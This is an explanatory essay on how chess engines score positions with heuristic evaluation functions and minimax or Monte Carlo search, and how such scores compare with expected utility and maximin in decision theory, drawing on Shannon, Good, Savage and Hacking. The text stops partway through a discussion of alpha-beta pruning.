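# Heuristic scoring in game-playing programs and its relation to expected utility

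## How a program scores a position it cannot solve

Most chess engines, the programs that choose moves in chess, have worked the same way since the 1950s. The engine follows possible moves and replies some distance ahead, gives each position it reaches there a numerical score, and plays the move that leads to the best scores. An evaluation function produces each score from features visible on the board, such as which pieces remain and where they stand, without looking ahead. Programmers call this kind of scoring "heuristic" because it rests on rules of thumb rather than proof.

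The method works very well. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces it from the first designs on paper to Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The best-known program that uses it today is the free engine Stockfish, which is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, according to the release note for Stockfish 18.

In decision theory, the study of rational choice, the standard way to score an option is to consider how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is. Chess programmers mostly started instead from what strong players say about pieces and pawns, and from the fact that the exact answer exists but nobody can compute it.

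### Won, drawn or lost

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the classic account of the problem in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon noted that chess has no dice or hidden cards, and that both players know every move so far. A theorem from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book on game theory implies that every position in such a game belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. This is the position's true value, the result it has if both sides play perfectly.

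In principle, a program could determine whether a chess position is won, drawn or lost by listing every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. (Every game must end, because players can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.) These moves form a game tree, with the present position at its root, a branch for each move and a finished game at each tip. The program then works backwards from the tips. If it is White's turn and at least one move leads to a position that is won for White, the current position is also won for White. If no move wins but at least one draws, the position is a draw, and otherwise it is lost. The same rule with the colours swapped applies on Black's turns. Repeating these steps back to the root gives the result for the present position.

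The chess game tree is far too big to search to the end. Shannon took 30 legal moves as typical, so a move by White and a reply by Black give about 10<sup>3</sup> possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs has about 10<sup>120</sup> variations. He wrote that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need over 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move, though the division gives about 10<sup>106</sup> years. A dictionary listing the right move for every position is also impractical, because it would need roughly 10<sup>43</sup> entries.

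Programmers have computed small dictionaries of this kind, called tablebases, which hold the true value of positions with up to seven pieces, including kings and pawns. The full set takes up about 17 terabytes, according to *Syzygy tablebases* in Stockfish's documentation. Most positions in an ordinary game have many more pieces. Nobody has proved the true value of the starting position, though Shannon thought master games suggested a draw, since 25 of the 34 games in the world championship match between Capablanca and Alekhine were drawn.

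Some games have an exact evaluation function that is easy to compute. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles, and the function uses the pile sizes written in binary, one above the other. If every column of digits contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play; otherwise that player can win. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. A machine with such a function can play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Shannon doubted that anyone would ever find a simple and exact function for chess, because its rules are so arbitrary and complicated.

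### Shannon's formula

He therefore proposed an approximate one, built from the advice in chess manuals. Players have long reckoned a queen at about nine pawns, a rook at five, and a bishop or a knight at three. They also prefer positions in which their pieces have many moves, and they dislike certain pawn formations. Shannon turned this into arithmetic:

*f*(*P*) = 200 Δ*K* + 9 Δ*Q* + 5 Δ*R* + 3 (Δ*B* + Δ*N*) + Δ*P* − 0.5 (Δ*D* + Δ*S* + Δ*I*) + 0.1 Δ*M* + …

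On the left, *P* stands for the position. On the right, *K*, *Q*, *R*, *B*, *N* and *P* count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and Δ before a letter means White's count minus Black's. *D*, *S* and *I* count three kinds of weak pawn: doubled (two on the same file), backward (left behind by their neighbours and unable to advance safely) and isolated (with no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file). *M* is mobility, the number of legal moves. A positive total favours White. The king's weight of 200 accounts for checkmate. It exceeds everything else combined, so no other gain can make up for losing the king. The dots stand for further terms that a serious program would need.

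In one position with few pieces, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a knight on c6 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. (The letter gives the file, counted from White's left, and the number gives the rank, counted from White's side.) White would have 20 legal moves on its turn: twelve with the rook, six with the pawns and two with the king. Black would have 17 on its turn.

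| Term | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kings | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Queens | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Bishops and knights | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawns | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Legal moves | 20 | 17 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| **Score** | | | | **+1.8** |

The extra half point comes from Black's pawn on a7, which is isolated because Black has no pawn on the b-file. Shannon called the 0.5 and 0.1 weights his own rough estimates and offered the whole formula only as an illustration.

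Suppose Black moves the knight from c6 to b4. The knight has one fewer move there, so White's score rises from +1.8 to +1.9. But the knight was guarding d8, and White can now checkmate by moving the rook there, since Black's own pawns shut the king in. The score doesn't reflect this because the formula uses only the current position, and the mate is one move away.

### Looking ahead

The remedy is to search before scoring. Programmers measure how far a search goes in plies, one ply being one move by one player. A position at which the program stops and applies the evaluation function is a leaf of the search. It lies far short of the end of the game in most cases, so the tree that a program examines is only the top of the full game tree. (Shannon added that the formula makes sense only at leaves where no exchange of pieces is under way.)

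His example has two plies. White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine leaves. The program scores all nine and assumes that Black, who wants a low score, will pick the reply with the lowest one. The lowest score is +1 after White's first option, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White wants a high score, so it plays the first. Black's other two replies to that move lead to scores of +1 or higher, but how much higher doesn't affect White's choice. A reply to the second move might well lead to a leaf worth +20 for White, but Black would have no reason to choose it.

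This is minimax search. In symbols, if *P<sub>ij</sub>* is the position after White's move *i* and Black's reply *j*, White chooses the *i* that attains

max<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*P<sub>ij</sub>*).

For four plies the formula becomes max min max min, with one operation for each ply. The order of the operations matters because the players move in turn, each knowing what the other has just done. A back-up rule calculates a position's value from the values of the positions that follow it. Alternating maximum and minimum is the oldest back-up rule in computer chess, and it yields true values when the tree runs to the end of every game. In practice, the program applies the same rule to estimates at the bottom of the tree instead of results.

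Each additional ply multiplies the work by about 30. Shannon calculated that searching three moves by each side, or six plies, would require about 10<sup>9</sup> evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at one evaluation per microsecond. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions a second, so it could score 10<sup>9</sup> positions in about two seconds.

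Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006 and first succeeded in the board game Go, grows its tree selectively and averages the results. The program makes many passes through the tree. On each pass it starts at the present position and goes down move by move, favouring moves that did well on earlier passes but giving some preference to moves it has hardly tried. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds the position and evaluates it. Early versions did this by playing random moves to the end of the game, while newer ones use a neural network. The program then adds the result to a running average at every position along the path. It therefore searches promising lines more deeply than poor ones, whereas the plain minimax search that Shannon described searches every line to the same depth. Plaat recalls that this seemed strange to researchers used to minimax, because the new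 method deliberately left moves out. Because the program averages results, a strong reply by the opponent lowers a move's value gradually, as more passes go through that reply, whereas in minimax search a single such reply settles the move's value at once.

### What the leading engines use in 2026

Some top programs use the first kind of search and others use the second. Stockfish is the main example of the first. The developers removed its hand-written evaluation, a much more elaborate descendant of Shannon's formula, from the code in August 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo points (the unit of chess ratings) weaker than its replacement, a neural network known as NNUE. The network is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and after a typical move the program has to recalculate only parts of it. According to Stockfish's documentation, the network's output goes into alpha-beta search,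 a form of minimax search that skips branches that cannot affect the choice. The 2026 release note for Stockfish 19 describes the current version of the network, which the developers trained on hundreds of billions of positions.

Leela Chess Zero is an example of the second kind. It uses a much larger network within Monte Carlo tree search. For each position, the network typically produces probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, a probability for each legal move, and an estimate of how long the game will last (Leela Chess Zero, *Overview*). One such network has 191.3 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Leela Chess Zero, *Transformer Progress*, 2024). *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a network of about the same size inside Leela.

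Results favour Stockfish, but not by enough to suggest that the other approach is mistaken. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat Reckless, a newer engine, by 59 points to 41 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in early 2026. Leela lost the previous season's final. Monroe and colleagues call Stockfish generally the strongest engine but also record several tournaments that Leela won ahead of it. The two projects are not fully separate, since Stockfish's developers used a Leela network to score the positions on which they trained their own.

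### Utility, expected utility and maximin

Decision theory starts from outcomes. A utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for the person choosing, with higher numbers for outcomes that the person prefers. Where the outcome of an option is uncertain, its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = *p*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub>*.

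The standard theory recommends the option for which this sum is greatest.

Suppose that a player can exchange queens, which leads to a certain draw, or sacrifice a knight, which wins the game with probability 0.6 and loses it with probability 0.4. Let a win have utility 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The sacrifice then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, against 0.5 for the exchange, so the player should sacrifice the knight. A player who values a draw at 0.7 should exchange queens instead. Both players prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, and they should choose different moves only because they assign different utilities to the draw.

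A scale is ordinal if only the order of its numbers has meaning. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because the winner may finish one second ahead of the runner-up, who may finish a minute ahead of the next racer. A scale is cardinal if the ratios of its differences also have meaning. Temperature in degrees Celsius is cardinal because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is twice the step from 20 to 25, and remains so after conversion to Fahrenheit, even though the zero and the size of a degree change. Expected utility requires a cardinal scale, and von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to construct one from choices between gambles. On a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1, a draw has utility 0.7 for a player who is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble that wins with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses.

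The maximin criterion needs only an ordinal scale of outcomes and no probabilities. It selects the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The worst result of the sacrifice is a loss and the worst result of the exchange is a draw, so maximin selects the exchange, whether a draw counts for 0.5 or 0.7. Its drawback is that it would still select the exchange if the sacrifice had a 99 per cent chance of winning.

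### Three values or a continuous range

An exact evaluation function for chess would have only three values: +1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one. Shannon's approximate function varies almost continuously, from small fractions of a pawn to a queen and beyond. He thought this was right because, in practical play, a player who is a queen ahead has an easy win, while a player who is a pawn ahead may have a very difficult one. That difference would disappear between perfect players. Shannon imagined two of them looking at the starting position, after which one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

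Two positions that score +9 and +1 can therefore have the same true value, in which case the difference between them has to do with players who make mistakes. Shannon wrote that the principles behind his formula are generalisations from many games and have only "a kind of statistical validity", which suggests that positions with higher scores should be won more often. But he based the weights on players' lore and his own guesses, not on counts of wins, and nothing in the formula ensures that going from +1 to +2 adds as much to the chance of winning as going from +8 to +9. He also pointed out that changing the weights changes the machine's style of play, which suggests that the score is not simply a measurement of the position. The rook and three pawns in the position above score +1.8 against the knight and four, but it is unclear what that number measures.

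## How a score differs from expected utility and from maximin

Minimax search judges each move by its worst-case score, and how cautious that is depends on what the scores stand for. The three rules are easiest to compare in one notation. As before, *P<sub>ij</sub>* is the position after one's own move *i* and the opponent's reply *j*, and *f*(*P<sub>ij</sub>*) is its score. Its true value, *v*(*P<sub>ij</sub>*), is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A player who maximises expected utility also needs *q<sub>ij</sub>*, the probability that the opponent answers move *i* with reply *j*, and *u*(*P<sub>ij</sub>*), the utility of reaching that position.

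| Rule | Choose the move *i* that attains | What the player needs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax search over scores | max<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*P<sub>ij</sub>*) | An evaluation function |
| Maximin over true values | max<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*j*</sub> *v*(*P<sub>ij</sub>*) | The solution of the game from every *P<sub>ij</sub>* |
| Expected utility | max<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *q<sub>ij</sub>* *u*(*P<sub>ij</sub>*) | Probabilities for the replies and a utility for every *P<sub>ij</sub>* |

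The first two formulas have the same form, but only maximin over true values gives a guarantee about the result. If the smallest true value after a move is 0, the player can force at least a draw. If the smallest score is +0.5, the program can guarantee only that it will reach a leaf that its evaluation function scores at +0.5 or more. It may still lose from there, perhaps to a checkmate that the score did not reflect, as in the earlier position with Black's knight on b4.

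### Good's formula

A position in the middle of a game has no obvious utility, so *u*(*P<sub>ij</sub>*) needs some explanation. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave one in *A Five-Year Plan for Automatic Chess* (1968). He treated the position as a gamble on the result of the game. Let *p<sub>W</sub>*, *p<sub>D</sub>* and *p<sub>L</sub>* be the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and let *u<sub>W</sub>*, *u<sub>D</sub>* and *u<sub>L</sub>* be the player's utilities for those results. The position's expected utility is then

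*p<sub>W</sub>u<sub>W</sub>* + *p<sub>D</sub>u<sub>D</sub>* + *p<sub>L</sub>u<sub>L</sub>*.

The three chances add up to 1, so *p<sub>D</sub>* equals 1 − *p<sub>W</sub>* − *p<sub>L</sub>*. Substituting this gives

*u<sub>D</sub>* + *p<sub>W</sub>*(*u<sub>W</sub>* − *u<sub>D</sub>*) − *p<sub>L</sub>*(*u<sub>D</sub>* − *u<sub>L</sub>*).

The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. One can therefore subtract *u<sub>D</sub>* and divide by *u<sub>W</sub>* − *u<sub>D</sub>* without changing which gamble comes out ahead, as long as the player prefers a win to a draw. What remains is

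*p<sub>W</sub>* − *λp<sub>L</sub>*, where *λ* = (*u<sub>D</sub>* − *u<sub>L</sub>*) / (*u<sub>W</sub>* − *u<sub>D</sub>*).

On this scale a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −*λ*. Here *λ* is how much worse a loss is than a draw for the player, divided by how much better a win is than a draw.

*λ* equals 1 only if a draw is worth exactly halfway between a loss and a win. In that case the formula ranks positions in the same order as the expected score. The expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw, which equals ½ + ½(*p<sub>W</sub>* − *p<sub>L</sub>*). The player described earlier, who valued a draw at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, has a *λ* of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If a tournament awards three points for a win and one for a draw, a player who cares only about points has a *λ* of ½. A player who must win the last game of a match to take the title gets nothing from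 a draw and has a *λ* of 0.

Different values of *λ* can reverse a choice, as they do for these two positions:

| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | Utility if *λ* = ½ | Utility if *λ* = 1 | Utility if *λ* = 7/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Sharp | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.20 | −0.27 |

A player with a *λ* of 7/3 should prefer an immediate draw to the sharp position, while a player with a *λ* of ½ should seek it out. An evaluation function that returns a single number could easily give both positions +0.5, and then neither player could tell from the score which one to aim for. (Some programs do let the user change how much a draw is worth.)

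### Two moves and three verdicts

Suppose a player has two moves, A and B, the opponent has two replies to each, and *λ* is 1. The player estimates the chances as follows.

| Reply | Score | Chance of the reply | Win / draw / loss | Utility | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first reply | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 / 0.60 / 0.10 | 0.20 | Draw |
| A, second reply | +0.6 | 0.5 | 0.33 / 0.59 / 0.08 | 0.25 | Draw |
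| B, first reply | +0.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 / 0.60 / 0.15 | 0.10 | Draw |
| B, second reply | +3.0 | 0.4 | 0.96 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.95 | Win |

A minimax program compares the lowest scores, +0.5 for A and +0.3 for B, and plays A. The expected utility is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.225 for A and 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.44 for B, so a player who maximises expected utility plays B. The worst true value is a draw after either move, so a player who applies maximin to true values is indifferent, even though B gives the opponent a harder choice.

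B is worth choosing only if the opponent might make the second reply, which loses the game. The minimax program gives that reply no weight because the opponent has a better one. On the utilities in the table, B is the better move if the chance of the losing reply is more than 0.125/0.85, or about 15 per cent. Below that, A is better. Minimax search therefore makes the same choice as maximizing expected utility would for a player who is certain that the opponent will always choose the lowest-scoring reply, provided that higher scores also go with higher utilities. In a deeper search, the player must also be certain of choosing its own later moves by the same scores. Such certainty is hard to justify, because the opponent may use a different evaluation function and both sides will see further ahead when they reach the later positions.

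### What the score leaves out

Averaging scores in pawns can rank moves wrongly because equal differences in score don't always represent equal differences in utility. In the table, utility rises by 0.05 for each tenth of a pawn between +0.3 and +0.6. If it kept rising at that rate, a score of +3.0 would have a utility of 1.45, which is better than winning the game. The increase must therefore slow down somewhere, but a player can't tell where from the score alone. Suppose a third move leads to a leaf worth +0.1 nine times in ten and +9 otherwise, depending on the opponent's reply. Its average score is +0.99, well above A's +0.55. But +0.1 corresponds to a utility of about 0 and +9 to at most 1, so the move's expected utility is at most 0.1, less than half of A's. A minimax program avoids this error because it only compares scores.

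A single number also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose White will later choose between two continuations, and each, as far as the program can tell now, has an even chance of being a forced win and is otherwise a draw. Each is worth 0.5 on Good's scale, so taking the maximum values the choice at 0.5. But White will be closer to both positions when it chooses. If it can tell by then which ones are wins, it will fail to win only if both are draws. The chance of that is 0.25 if the two are independent, so the choice is worth 0.75. If the program would learn nothing more about the continuations before the choice, 0.5 would be right.

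The best move also depends on how likely each reply is. In the example, a player who lowers the probability of the losing reply from 0.4 to 0.1, and changes nothing else, should switch from B to A. Refining the evaluation function can't supply these probabilities, because the board doesn't show how much time the opponent has left or how well the opponent calculates. Programs that model the opponent have to use information that isn't on the board.

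A program could fix one of these omissions without fixing the others. Its evaluation function might return accurate chances of a win, a draw and a loss while its search still assumed that the opponent would always choose the lowest-scoring reply. Or the program might have a very good model of the opponent but use it to average scores that should not be averaged.

### Uncertainty about a fact of logic

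If the chances in Good's formula are the chances of how this particular game will end, even someone who knew every position's true value could be unsure of them, because players make mistakes. The first leaf after A, for example, is a true draw, but the player gives it a 10 per cent chance of a loss. A player can lose a drawn position only by making a mistake, so the 10 per cent allows only for the player's own future errors. A perfect player would put the chance of a loss at zero, but might still hope to win through an opponent's mistake.

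But programs also need estimates of the true value itself, and what a probability means there is much less clear. Whether White can force a win from a given position follows from the rules of chess, just as the digits of π follow from its definition. The usual axioms of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a reasoner who fully obeyed them would give "White can force a win from here" a probability of either 1 or 0.

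In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage developed the standard theory of expected utility for a person who supplies both the probabilities and the utilities. He knew that real people are not ideal reasoners. He noted that anyone who believed the axioms of mathematics and everything they imply could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. He concluded that logic is a crude description of how people think and is mainly useful as a standard for finding inconsistencies in their beliefs. He wanted to use his own postulates about preference in the same way.

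Savage's theory has a way to handle ignorance, but applying it to a chess position would mean giving a positive probability to something impossible. In Savage's best-known example, a man has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth, possibly rotten, egg into it, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If he also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, Savage counts four possible states of the world instead of two, depending on whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. A chess player could likewise allow for one state in which the position is won and another in which it is drawn. But while a rotten egg really might or might not spoil an omelette, one of the two chess states contradicts the rules of the game.

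Good called a probability that someone reads off a position without analysing the moves ahead a "superficial probability". With the knight on b4, a player who counts material might give White a 0.7 chance of having a forced win. The player then looks one move further, sees the checkmate on d8 and changes the 0.7 to 1. The player has learned nothing that the position did not already imply, whereas in the textbook account people revise a probability when they learn a new fact about the world. In a 1977 paper, Good called probabilities that can change through thinking alone "dynamic probabilities". An evaluation function that returns chances of winning supplies the starting values, and the search revises them.

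The philosopher Ian Hacking had proposed a change to the theory itself in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). On the usual definition, people's probabilities are coherent only if they respect every logical relation between statements, even those the people have never noticed. Hacking replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. People may then give a positive probability to any statement they don't know to be false, and need to be certain only of what they know to be true. So someone who has not found the checkmate can give White's forced win a probability of 0.7 without breaking a rule.

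The weaker standard gives less guidance. The usual theory provides a rule for revising beliefs after new evidence, because it fixes in advance what each belief should become if the evidence arrives. It is much less helpful for revising beliefs after a calculation. It also gives no reason to start with 0.7 instead of 0.5 or 0.9, so a program has to choose its starting value from experience with similar positions.

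### Positions as small worlds

Even without the logical problem, no one could plan a whole game as expected utility requires. Savage treated a chain of decisions as a single choice of a policy that specifies what to do in every eventuality. He called this the "Look before you leap" principle and contrasted it with the proverb about crossing a bridge when you come to it. Following the principle to its limit would mean choosing a policy for the rest of one's life in every detail, which he called "utterly ridiculous". He added that even a game of chess is beyond human power to plan this way. People therefore have to isolate a smaller problem and apply the principle within it. He called this smaller problem a small world, as opposed to the grand world that contains everything.

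In Savage's example, Jones must choose between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. A small-world analysis treats each option as a sure enjoyment. But how much Jones will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the money. The convertible's utility in the small world is therefore the expected utility of buying it in the grand world, which includes these uncertainties.

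A leaf in a chess program has the same structure. The program treats the position as a final outcome and gives it a number, although most of the game may still lie ahead. To serve as a utility, that number must already be an expected utility over everything that could happen afterwards. Good's *p<sub>W</sub>* − *λp<sub>L</sub>* makes this sum explicit, whereas a score of +0.5 in pawns does not and may not correspond to any such sum.

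Savage then asked whether a small world gives the right answers. He found, somewhat to his surprise, that the hidden expectations always work as utilities in any small world that satisfies his postulates, but that the probabilities can be wrong. Suppose a player thinks the opponent is equally likely to be strong or weak. An extra pawn would add 0.3 to the player's expected utility against a strong opponent but only 0.1 against a weak one, whom the player would probably beat anyway. Given a choice between a pawn if the opponent is strong and a pawn if the opponent is weak, the player should take the first offer, which adds 0.15 to expected utility, while the second adds 0.05. An observer who treated the pawn as a prize of fixed worth would infer that the player thinks a strong opponent is three times as likely as a weak one, when the player thinks they are equally likely.

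To rule this out, the difference in worth between two consequences must, on average, stay the same whichever small-world event occurs. Savage thought people could safely assume this for a lottery with numbered tickets drawn from a drum, since the numbers have no bearing on the rest of a person's life. An opponent's reply, however, is evidence about the opponent. Someone who has just given the losing reply to move B is more likely than before to be weak or short of time. The utility of 0.95 is correct only if it takes that into account, which an evaluation function can't do if its only input is the board. Savage could not find a practical test of whether a small world was sound, and he admitted that this was "ground for caution".

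Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, takes Savage to have called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world, and objects that modern Bayesians apply it everywhere. This somewhat overstates what Savage wrote. He used those words about carrying the look-before-you-leap principle to extremes, and immediately went on to argue that the principle was still the right thing to study. He kept the single grand decision as his ideal and hoped that small worlds would reproduce it in miniature. But he also said that he could give no general rule for selecting small worlds and that the selection might come down to judgement and experience. Binmore's objection therefore has some force against anyone who takes that selection for granted.

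Chess resembles both a small-world and a large-world problem. *Are Rational Actor Models Rational Outside Small Worlds* contrasts a manufacturer who uses geometry to find the soup can that needs the least tin with an engineer who designs a flight control system for conditions that nobody can fully specify. The manufacturer's small-world problem has a provable best answer, but the engineer's large-world problem may have none. A chess player knows the rules completely, and a best move certainly exists. In most positions, though, the player has no more chance than the engineer of proving which choice is best, because the calculation is too long.

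### Whether coherence arguments apply to a program

The usual argument for expected utility is that people who depart from it can end up worse off for certain. Someone who prefers one option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first might pay a small sum for each exchange and end up with the original option and less money. Savage wrote that noticing such a cycle among his own preferences made him as uncomfortable as noticing a contradiction among his beliefs. A minimax program cannot produce such a cycle within a single search, because it ranks the moves by one number.

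Playing A in the earlier example is not incoherent either. It conflicts with the utilities and reply probabilities in the table, but an ordinary minimax program doesn't assign probabilities to replies. A player who holds those beliefs and wants to maximise expected utility should play B. It does not follow that a program should form beliefs about its opponent, because that depends on how accurate they would be and how much time they would take.

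Bets help show what coherence requires of an agent with limited powers of calculation. Suppose an agent gives a win, a draw and a loss in a chess game the chances 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. It will pay a total of 1.10 for three tickets, one on each result, that each pay 1 if that result occurs. Only one ticket can pay, so the agent is certain to lose 0.10. The person selling the tickets doesn't need to know how to play chess, and the agent could have found the mistake by adding three numbers.

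An agent might give White a 0.7 chance of having a forced win when White has checkmate on the board. It will then sell a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if a forced win exists, and someone who has seen the checkmate can buy the ticket and gain 0.30 for certain. By the usual definition, this agent is as incoherent as the one whose chances add up to 1.1. But the buyer has profited from looking further ahead, much as a well-informed trader profits from a badly informed one. On Hacking's definition, the agent has done nothing wrong until it knows about the checkmate. Stronger chess players often exploit weaker ones this way, and the remedy is to see more, which takes more computation.

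Many inconsistencies lie between these extremes. An agent might think that White has a forced win with probability 0.6 in the present position and with probability 0.8 after a particular move by White. These probabilities conflict, because if White can force a win after the move, White can force one now by playing it. Someone who knew only the rules could buy a ticket from the agent for 0.60 that pays 1 if the first statement is true, and sell the agent a similar ticket on the second for 0.80. Whenever the second ticket paid out, so would the first, and the agent would lose at least 0.20. A one-ply search is enough to find the conflict, and raising the first probability to 0.8 removes it. Much of the work of a search is making the numbers for a position consistent with those for the positions that follow it. A search can't do this for the whole game, because the computation required rises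 too steeply with each ply.

So the coherence argument seems to apply to a limited agent when the agent could find the inconsistency with little effort, and to apply less as the effort required increases. Savage gave similar advice, that a person should look before leaping as long as looking doesn't take unreasonable time or expense.

Minimax search ignores how much a player would gain if the opponent made a mistake. Suppose that two moves both lead to +0.1 after the best reply, but that a mistake by the opponent leads to +5 after the first and +3 after the second. Minimax rates the moves equally. If a higher score means a better position, a player who thinks a mistake is equally likely after either move should prefer the first, however small the chance. Making a program take this into account would slow the search, because alpha-beta search saves most of its time by not computing scores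 like these.

Coherence is also not enough for good play. A program could give every unfinished position the same probability of being a forced win for White, say 0.3. Those probabilities would be consistent from one position to the next except near the end of the game, and elsewhere a bookmaker who knew only the rules could not profit from them. But the program would have no reason to prefer one move over another until its search could reach a finished game.

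## When only the order of the scores matters

A minimax program would play the same moves if its programmer stretched or squeezed the scale of scores, as long as the scores stayed in the same order. The scores therefore don't need to be utilities, or to measure anything in particular, for minimax to work. Their sizes start to matter when the program averages them or measures the gaps between them.

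### Why stretching the scale changes nothing

A function *g* is strictly increasing if *g*(*x*) < *g*(*y*) whenever *x* < *y*. Cubing a number is an example. Another is *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which maps every score to a number between −1 and +1. Suppose the program replaces the score *f*(*P*) at every leaf with *g*(*f*(*P*)).

Consider a position where it is White's turn and the positions that follow have the values *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>*. If *x<sub>k</sub>* is the largest, then *x<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *x<sub>k</sub>* for every *i*. It follows that *g*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) ≤ *g*(*x<sub>k</sub>*), so *g*(*x<sub>k</sub>*) is the largest of the new values. In symbols,

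max(*g*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), …, *g*(*x<sub>n</sub>*)) = *g*(max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>*)).

The same argument with the inequalities reversed works for the minimum. So each position one ply above the leaves has the value *g*(*v*), where *v* is its old value. The same holds for the positions one ply higher, and so on up to the root. A move that used to be worth *v<sub>i</sub>* is now worth *g*(*v<sub>i</sub>*), and *g*(*v<sub>i</sub>*) is greater than *g*(*v<sub>j</sub>*) exactly when *v<sub>i</sub>* is greater than *v<sub>j</sub>*. So White's best move is the same as before, and any moves tied for best are still tied.

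In Shannon's two-ply example, White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6. Cubing all nine leaf scores changes the moves' values to +1, −343 and −216, and White still plays the first move.

The proof works only if *g* is strictly increasing. Rounding to the nearest whole pawn is not strictly increasing, because +0.6 and +1.4 both become +1. The program must also apply *g* to the finished score, not to the terms inside it. In Shannon's formula, a rook and a pawn together count for 6, as do a bishop and a knight. Squaring the separate piece values would change these totals to 26 and 18.

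Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, point out that a minimax program could do without numbers. It could pass the positions themselves up the tree if it could tell which of any two was better. Many evaluation functions would then be equally good. In chess, any function that scored every won position above every drawn one, and every drawn one above every lost one, would never lead a program to throw away a win or a draw, however it spaced the scores.

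### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta search, the kind that Stockfish uses, finds a move as good as the one that plain minimax search would choose, but leaves out much of the tree. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the leaves have these scores:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +2 | +6 | +2 |
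| B | +3 | +1 | +9 | +1 |
| C | 0 | +7 | +5 | 0 |

The program works through the table row by row, from left to right.

1. It scores all three replies to A. The lowest score is +2, so White can be sure of at least +2 by playing A.
2. It scores the first reply to B at +3, which leaves open whether B is better than A. The second reply scores +1. Black can now hold White to +1 or less after B, so B can't be as good as A, and the program skips the third reply.
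3. It scores the first reply to C at 0. C can't be as good as A either, so the program skips the other two replies.

The program has scored six leaves out of nine, and the other three could have had any scores. If the third reply to B led to +900, Black would not choose it, and if it led to −900, B would be even worse.

In a deeper tree, the program can also skip some of White's moves. Suppose Black has a reply that holds White to +2, and the program is examining a different reply. If it finds that White can answer with a move worth +5, it can drop this reply without looking at White's other moves, because Black already has a better one. The program therefore keeps two numbers as it goes down the tree. Alpha is the highest value White can already be sure of on the way to the present position, and beta is the lowest value to which Black can already hold White. According to Abramson's *Control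 Strategies for Two-Player Games*, alpha starts at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity, and the program ignores any branch whose value must fall outside that range.

Each decision to skip a branch depends only on which of two scores is higher. Applying a strictly increasing *g* to the scores doesn't change any of these comparisons. If the program examines the moves in the same order, it also skips the same branches and does the same amount of work.

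How much it can skip depends on that order. If the program had taken C, then B, then A, and had looked at Black's replies from the highest score to the lowest, it would have scored all nine leaves. If it had looked at White's best move first and Black's best reply to each move first, it would have needed to score only five.

The five leaves are the fewest that can prove the answer. To show that White can get at least +2, the program must check all three replies to A. To show that White can't get more, it must check one good reply to each of the three moves. That makes six leaves, but the +2 leaf appears in both groups. For *b* moves in every position and a search of *n* plies, the same reasoning gives

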